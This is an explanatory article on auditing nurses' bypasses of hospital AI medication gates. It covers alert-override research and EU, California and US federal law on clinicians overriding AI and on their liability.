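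Suppose a nurse saves 5 minutes by skipping a check, but loses 45 minutes to interviews and retraining if a reviewer finds out. If p is the chance of a review, the nurse gains time on average when 5(1−p) is greater than 45p, that is, when p is below 10%. The 11% chance for routine drugs in the example would be just enough to deter this misuse. Someone stealing opioids gains much more. If that gain were worth 45 minutes, the hospital would have to review more than half of those bypasses to deter the theft.

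Harsher punishment would reduce the number of reviews needed, but Blocki and colleagues also account for its harm, since a fearful workplace is less productive. For bypasses this harm could be large, because a frightened nurse may leave a patient waiting.

Yan and colleagues used the 2018 model to decide the order in which auditors should check different types of alert. If auditors always start with the same type and run out of time, a violator can choose a type that they never reach. The model therefore picks the order at random, with chosen probabilities, and caps the time spent on each type. This method did better than simpler ones on 1.5 months of Vanderbilt's logs.

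Too few audits may achieve almost nothing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models people who report which category they belong to, where some categories pay better than others. If the audit budget is below a certain threshold, everyone claims the best-paid category, and the auditor does best by spending the whole budget checking that claim. The equivalent at an AI gate would be a log in which every bypass has the reason "Patient can't wait".

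Hospitals can also combine audits with warnings. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies software that sometimes tells a user that the access may be investigated and asks whether to continue. Suppose a hospital can review only 20% of opioid bypasses but would need to review more than half to deter a thief. If it shows a warning for a random third of the bypasses and reviews 60% of those, it still reviews 20% overall, but a thief who sees the warning has a good reason to stop.

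In tests on more than 10 million real accesses at Vanderbilt, this approach gave the auditor better results than audits without warnings. The model includes a penalty for deterring honest users. Deterring them would do more harm at a drug cabinet than in a record system, because an honest user who backs out may have a patient in pain.

The models behind these results assume that a person plans a violation, knows the chance of an audit and weighs it against the gain. This is plausible for drug theft or for reading a celebrity's record, but a higher audit rate won't deter a tired nurse who taps the wrong button by mistake. The 2018 model also assumes that the hospital loses only as much as the violator gains, but a nurse who saves five minutes may harm a patient far more than she benefits.

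In Blocki and colleagues' model, a violator can choose another target or, with a small extension, do nothing. Hospital staff can also use workarounds that are never logged, so reviewing more bypasses could shift some misuse to those workarounds. The tests used stored logs and an imagined attacker, so they can't show how real staff would respond.

Not every reviewer can judge every case. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the audit game model to auditors who can each check only certain targets, such as managers who audit only the people who report to them. At an AI gate, a pharmacist can judge whether a drug was dangerous, while the ward manager knows whether the ward was short of staff that night. It would be better if someone else also reviewed the manager's ward, since a high bypass rate may reflect the manager's own staffing decisions.

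### What the log can't show

A falling bypass rate may be good news, but it may also mean that staff are using workarounds that don't appear in the log. If the AI is no faster and the ward has no more staff than before, someone should watch a few drug rounds. Comparing the drugs missing from the cabinet with the doses given to each patient can also reveal drugs taken out under the wrong name.

Logs also leave out much of what the staff member was dealing with. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* lists noise, interruptions and time pressure among the factors its data couldn't capture. A reviewer who sees that a nurse skipped a three-second check may not know that another patient had just collapsed.

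The reason code often doesn't show whether an override was justified. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own explanation 13,461 times, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

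A decision can be sound even when the recorded reason is missing or useless. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. This figure can't be extended to all 4.2 million, because the sample included similar numbers of most alert types, while 80% of the real alerts concerned duplicate drugs. Slight and colleagues also found that unexplained overrides could have a reason. In 80 of their 496 overrides, providers chose "other" without explanation, and the notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them. Both findings depended on someone reading the patients' records.

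### Review has to lead to repair

If reviewers find that most bypasses are justified, something is wrong with the gate and somebody has to fix it. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), nobody was responsible for doing so.

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, analysed the rules behind the VA's clinical alerts using a method from other safety-critical industries that looks for missing feedback and unclear responsibilities. The VA had about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. Data already existed on how often each rule fired and how often clinicians overrode it, but no group was assigned to review it. The managers mostly learned that a rule was broken when a clinician chose to report it.

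Several of the VA's problems would prevent the kind of review described above. The detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, so nobody could compare one quarter with the next. The override rate of about 90% included messages whose only button was "OK", which nobody could accept or reject. For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 alerts have only an "OK" button, and clinicians override 400 of the other 500. The true override rate is 80%, but counting every "OK" as an override would give 90%.

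Many groups at the VA assumed that the health IT team owned the rules. But that team had neither the time nor the responsibility to judge whether a rule was still clinically useful. It also received no feedback from investigations of patient harm, even when a rule had caused the harm. Thomas and colleagues recommend giving every rule a formal owner who checks whether it works and updates it when medical guidelines change. They also want each live rule linked to a record of why the hospital introduced it.

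An AI gate needs an owner for the same reasons, someone who has the authority to change its threshold, exempt a group of patients or turn it off. This may be harder to arrange for AI because the developer usually controls the model. About a third of the VA's rules also came from a supplier, and the VA was sometimes several versions behind because it hadn't heard about updates.

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has a method for deciding which alerts to repair first. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked at about 1,500 pop-up alerts over six months. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all the overrides. Eight of those had high but steady rates, and the rates of the other three had risen sharply.

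The team showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could often explain a problem immediately. The alert with the most overrides was a prompt for doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, and they overrode it 99% of the time. It tended to appear when a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Training would not have made the doctors comply, because the alert interrupted the wrong person at the wrong time.

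The panel couldn't explain one of the three increases in overrides. It involved an alert that warned when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides of this alert had jumped in April 2023, mostly at one hospital. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software. Interviews with the ward showed that overrides rose partly because the group had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the precautions staff needed to take. The alert also went to bedside nurses, many of them new, who thought monitoring isolation was the infection control team's job.

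Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without a pop-up. A review of users alone would have found a group of nurses who ignored an infection warning. The researchers identified the alert from the data but needed interviews to find the cause. They acknowledge that the method's long-term effect on alert fatigue and patients still needs study.

A rule can also be faulty from the start. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the same drug there, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. About a tenth of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the allergy record, and the rest concerned related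 drugs.

Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts, perhaps safely. The estimate assumes that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it. The hospital would need to confirm this before changing the rule. It also has to consider that doctors may have been overriding alerts out of habit. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expected false alarms and picked a meaningless reason for overriding, such as the default.

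An AI gate could have the same fault if the model receives the allergy list but not the record of drugs the patient has already taken. Bypasses and overrides would then cluster among patients with recorded allergies, on every ward. The fix would be to give the model the missing data and then compare the bypass and override rates for those patients before and after.

Some gates will not be worth repairing. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, propose that hospitals monitor overrides by user group, watch for drift (a gradual change in the data or in the model's accuracy) and define criteria for withdrawing an AI tool. Nobody has yet tested the framework on patients. A hospital could start with a simple rule, for example that if reviewers trace more than half of the bypasses for one drug to a fault in the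 AI for two months in a row, the owner has to fix the gate or remove it for that drug by a set date.

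## What does the law say about staff who proceed without the AI?

Legislators in the EU and California have decided that people, rather than software, should have the final say over a patient's care. They have done much less for nurses who proceed before the AI has answered, and even less to protect those nurses' jobs. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does for staff | Does it cover going ahead before the AI has answered? |
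|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People who oversee the AI must be able to reject its output or not use it at all | Yes |
| California AB 1979 | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Providers must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment | Unclear |
| California SB 947 | Signed; applies from July 2027 | Employers can't discipline staff on software output alone | Only if software scores staff on their bypasses |
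| California AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have barred punishment based solely on overriding or relying on AI | Probably not |
| US Right to Override Act | Pending | Would guarantee timely overrides, bar retaliation and restrict named data | Probably not |

### Deciding not to use the AI under EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Developers must build the means of oversight into the product, tell the hospital what to set up, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They need a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

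Article 14 covers bypasses as well as overrides, because deciding not to use the system for one patient is a bypass. The "safe state" also matters for an AI gate, because patients may be worse off than before if stopping the model leaves every drug drawer locked. The gate should switch to a fallback check instead.

Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 gives its powers only to the people assigned to oversee the AI. If a hospital names only its chief pharmacist, a nurse at the drug cabinet at 3 am has no power under that article to proceed without the AI. A hospital can avoid this by assigning each person who uses the AI to oversee that particular use.

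A second gap arises when different companies build the AI and the lock. Suppose a developer sells a drug check whose warnings anyone can dismiss, and a hospital connects it to cabinets that stay locked until the check returns a result. The developer's product may comply with Article 14 even though nurses cannot open the cabinets without a result. The developer could prevent this by requiring a bypass in its instructions, which Article 26 obliges hospitals to follow.

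Article 14 is a rule about design, so it gives little protection to staff who bypass the AI. For example, a hospital could install a working bypass button and still discipline a nurse for pressing it.

Under the July 2026 amendment, this article applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for most medical devices, the same dates as the Act's logging duties. Until then, staff in the EU depend mainly on national law and their own hospital's policy.

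### AB 1979: judgment stays with the clinician

California's Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Sheppard's guide, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the act requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. If the law reserves a clinical function for licensed people, they may not let AI perform it on its own or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing it.

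Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step. A gate with no bypass would be hard to defend, because the clinician's judgment has no effect on what happens. It is less clear whether a gate that holds a drug for eight minutes and then offers a bypass could be defended.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers a bypass. The law's definition of clinical decision support includes AI that aids decisions about the timing of care, which seems to describe a check that holds back a drug. But the duty applies when the AI informs the patient's care, and a check that returned no result hasn't done so. A nurse could argue that the system as a whole informs care on her ward, even if it returned nothing that night.

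Enforcement is mostly through professional licensing. Sheppard explains that the state's medical boards deal with violations by physicians, and that licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. None of this gives a nurse a direct remedy if her manager punishes her for disagreeing with the AI.

World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Mercury News, says it is unclear whether the law bans any AI that hospitals now use. Spokespeople for two of its supporters, the bill's author and the California Nurses Association, gave no examples. The state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the final bill. The medical association had opposed earlier versions, which it thought would ban AI tools too broadly, until the author narrowed the wording.

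### SB 947: discipline based on software

Senate Bill (SB) 947 applies to employers, including hospitals, from 1 July 2027. Employers can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files, a supervisor's review or the employee's work. The law covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about employees.

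One worker's experience shows why this could matter. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes a woman who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, where software scores her empathy. She has struggled with it because she has a hoarse voice.

For bypasses, the law would mostly affect the automated flags that hospitals use to find misuse. A Californian hospital could still use these flags to choose which cases to read, but it couldn't discipline anyone based on a flag alone. A plain count of bypasses may fall outside the law because it isn't a score, but a ranking built from that count probably falls under it.

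Corroboration is useful only if it is independent. If a fast cabinet clock makes it look as if a nurse ignored a warning, a supervisor who reads the same log will agree with the software. The nurse's own account or the time on the AI server's clock would be better evidence.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), he shared the bill author's concerns but found the proposed rules too broad.

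SB 947 governs the evidence an employer needs to discipline staff, but it doesn't protect overriding an AI. A hospital could still discipline a nurse if it read ten of her overrides, disagreed with them and had a supervisor confirm that judgment.

### AB 2575 and the governor's veto

The June 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override or rely on an AI's output. The worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. Staff could also have asked for a list of the AI systems in use, with a summary of each one's intended use, known risks and validation.

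Newsom vetoed the bill the same day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight reports that he found the "solely based on" standard impractical as a test of evidence and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them.

The wording he objected to came from a compromise. In April, the bill barred retaliation for any override that the worker judged appropriate for the patient. Doctors' groups, hospitals and technology companies found the bill too broad, and its author agreed to changes. One change added the words "based solely on" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). Another removed a statement that staff should not suffer for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved.

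The word "solely" also makes the protection weak. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse, citing ten overrides of the AI and two late arrivals at work. She would probably lose her case because the overrides were not the sole reason, even if nobody is ever dismissed for being late twice.

The objection about expertise is more serious. A hospital that punishes someone for overriding the AI will usually give poor care as the reason, and the commissioner can't tell whether this is a pretext without judging the care. Outside clinicians could advise on such cases, as they do in malpractice suits, but that would take money and time.

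Despite their dispute, the California Hospital Association agrees with the nurses' union that clinicians should keep the final decision. The union is concerned about what happens when clinicians try to use that authority. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's president describes nurses as "the last line of defense for our patients" and says that employers want machines to overrule them. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, argued that employers press staff to defer to AI, and that staff then risk being blamed when it is wrong.

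The opposing coalition, which included the hospital association and the California Medical Association, told the committee that the bill would "impair clinical quality oversight". This argument has some force, because a hospital that fears a retaliation complaint may hesitate to question a bad override. The veto left unions with AB 1979's principle and SB 947's limit on evidence. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labor federation, told Johnson that there was still work to do on AI in health care.

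Azra Bihorac makes a similar point in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). She argues that leaving judgment to the clinician doesn't settle what happens when using that judgment means resisting a system the hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Any new bill will probably go to a different governor, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027 (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*).

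### The federal Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) is stronger than AB 2575 in several ways. It would require employers that use clinical AI to have a policy that lets health professionals override it "in a timely manner" when they judge at the time that an override is appropriate, or when one is necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override the AI.

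The word "timely" could affect how hospitals design hard stops. If a doctor can lift a block only by phoning a pharmacist, and nobody answers for 40 minutes, the hospital would struggle to show that it allows timely overrides.

The bill would bar employers from punishing staff for an override that meets this test, including through dismissal, bad performance reviews, worse schedules or retaliatory investigations. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and ten times as much for repeat violations. Staff could also sue.

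The bill's standard of proof differs sharply from California's "solely" standard. The bill borrows its rules from a federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under them, the nurse who was late twice would only have to show that her overrides contributed to her dismissal. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for lateness anyway.

The bill relies on the professional's own judgment, so the Labor Department needn't decide whether an override was good medicine. This avoids part of the problem that Newsom raised, but the bill could protect a sincere clinician who is often wrong. It also has nothing like AB 2575's protection for staff who follow an AI that turns out to be wrong.

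The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the AI's output. A nurse who gives metoclopramide without the AI's check because it has stalled hasn't contradicted any output, so the ban on punishment probably wouldn't protect her. Adding words such as "or proceeding when no output is available" would fix this.

If both chambers don't pass the bill before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

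### The conflict over named records

The Senate bill would also restrict how a hospital can use its log. Employers could not share override data on a specific professional, or on a group whose members others could reasonably identify. Override data means any data on whether staff followed or departed from an AI's output, including audit data. The two exceptions are telling patients about decisions in their own care and legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of law. Hospitals could still review how well the AI performs.

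The case for such a rule is that a nurse has a reason to follow the AI, even when she thinks it is wrong, if she knows her manager sees her override rate. The evidence for this is indirect. After Penda Health in Kenya made changes that included sending clinicians their individual rates, the clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved. Most of those warnings were probably sound, but a few were unsafe, and pressure to comply would push clinicians to follow those too.

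The case against it is that pooled figures hide differences between individuals. If ten nurses on a ward each face 40 AI checks a month, and nine of them bypass 2% of checks while the tenth bypasses 10%, the ward should expect 9 × 40 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.10 = 11.2 bypasses a month. The control chart described earlier flags a ward of this size at 17 bypasses, which would happen in only about 6% of months. A chart of the tenth nurse's own bypasses would flag her in about 58% of months.

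Pooling the data doesn't always hide identities either. If two nurses cover a ward at night, a count of that ward's night-time overrides is almost as identifying as a named record, and the bill would probably forbid sharing it.

The ban could also interfere with the patient's treatment. If the AI's warning about olanzapine arrives after the nurse has overridden a different warning on the same order, a pharmacist needs to know whom to call. Neither exception clearly covers that call. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so regulators might decide that contacting the nurse herself doesn't count, but an explicit exception would be safer.

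Under the exception for legal proceedings, a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain override records that identify a nurse by name, while a colleague who wanted to review the same cases to prevent another mistake might not be allowed to see them. After the Vanderbilt prosecution, many nurses would fear the lawyer's access more than the colleague's.

### Possible settlements

Hospitals could keep names in the log but control who sees them.

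By default, managers would get pooled figures: the number of bypasses and overrides, the reasons, and the AI's response times. Small groups would need to be combined. The night shifts of ten wards, for example, would form a group of 20 nurses instead of two. These figures are enough to find a slow AI, a busy ward or a faulty rule, which probably cause most bypasses.

The software could replace each staff number with a code, so that a reviewer at another site could look for individual patterns without learning who anyone is. The reviewer might see that N17 bypassed four of 40 checks in a month and read those four cases. In the earlier example of a hospital with 500 staff, about four blameless people would reach four bypasses each month. Reading their 16 cases would take about 48 minutes at three minutes a case, and no manager would learn their names. Coded data still concerns a specific professional,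 so the Senate bill as written might forbid this.

Reviewers would look up a staff member's name only for a listed cause, such as a patient who came to harm, a late warning that someone has to act on, missing drugs, or coded cases that look unjustified. The software would log who looked up the name and why, as break-the-glass access does for patient records. Unions are more likely to trust a list of causes that they helped to write. The Senate bill would create a suitable committee for this, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a seat for any union. It would meet at least quarterly, which is often enough to agree on the list but too rarely to handle individual cases.

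Peers could then judge the cases before any manager sees them. A nurse who works nights knows how it feels when one patient is vomiting and another is trying to climb out of bed, and will often judge more fairly than a manager. But colleagues may go easy on each other, so reviewers should come from a different ward and work with a pharmacist. Cases of suspected theft should go straight to investigators.

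It is hard to say whether either side would accept such an arrangement. Hospital managers would lose some of their access, and nurses would have to accept a record with their name on it. But the arrangement addresses each side's main argument, since the hospital could still find misuse and a nurse's ordinary overrides wouldn't reach the person who writes her performance review.

### Liability when a patient comes to harm

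Protection from an employer doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed. A malpractice case generally depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and AB 2575 expressly left that duty unchanged. It is harder to say how much the AI's recommendation affects a jury's view of reasonable care.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found.

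| What the account described | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants were much less sympathetic to the radiologist when he or she disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong didn't clearly protect the radiologist, since the first two rows don't differ significantly. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient, at least in the brain-bleed case.

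The participants answered questions about a short text, without a judge's instructions or a jury's discussion, so the percentages aren't reliable forecasts of real verdicts. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it gives clinicians a legal reason to follow the AI when in doubt, in addition to any pressure from managers.

A clinician who overrides the AI without writing down why is in the weakest position, because the log contains the warning but no reason for overriding it. A one-sentence note written at the time would help, such as "Single dose, patient can't keep tablets down, will watch for spasms." The clinician then has to follow through, which the providers that Slight and colleagues studied often failed to do. In court, failing to do the monitoring promised in the chart could look worse than having given no reason at all.

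If a nurse bypasses the AI and the hospital stores its late answer, as it should for the patient's sake, a jury may see a correct warning beside her name and assume that she ignored it. Accurate timestamps are her best defence, because they show that the warning came after the drawer opened.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the committee's analysis. This applies to clinicians who follow a wrong AI as well as to developers and hospitals. But a developer or hospital can still argue that the clinician should have overridden the AI. If a court accepts that the clinician's failure to do so was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the harm, the developer or hospital is not liable.

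AB 2575 would have removed that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. They could still have asked the jury to divide the blame. A jury might, for example, have found the developer 70% responsible for a wrong dose and the doctor who accepted it 30%, but the developer could not have argued that the doctor's mistake excused its own. Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message doesn't discuss this part of the bill, so the governor's view of it is unknown.

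With that provision gone, the design of the gate may matter in court. It is harder to argue that a nurse should have overridden the AI if she had no way to unlock the drawer without it. A developer or hospital that wants to rely on clinicians' judgment as a safeguard therefore has a legal as well as a medical reason to provide a working bypass.
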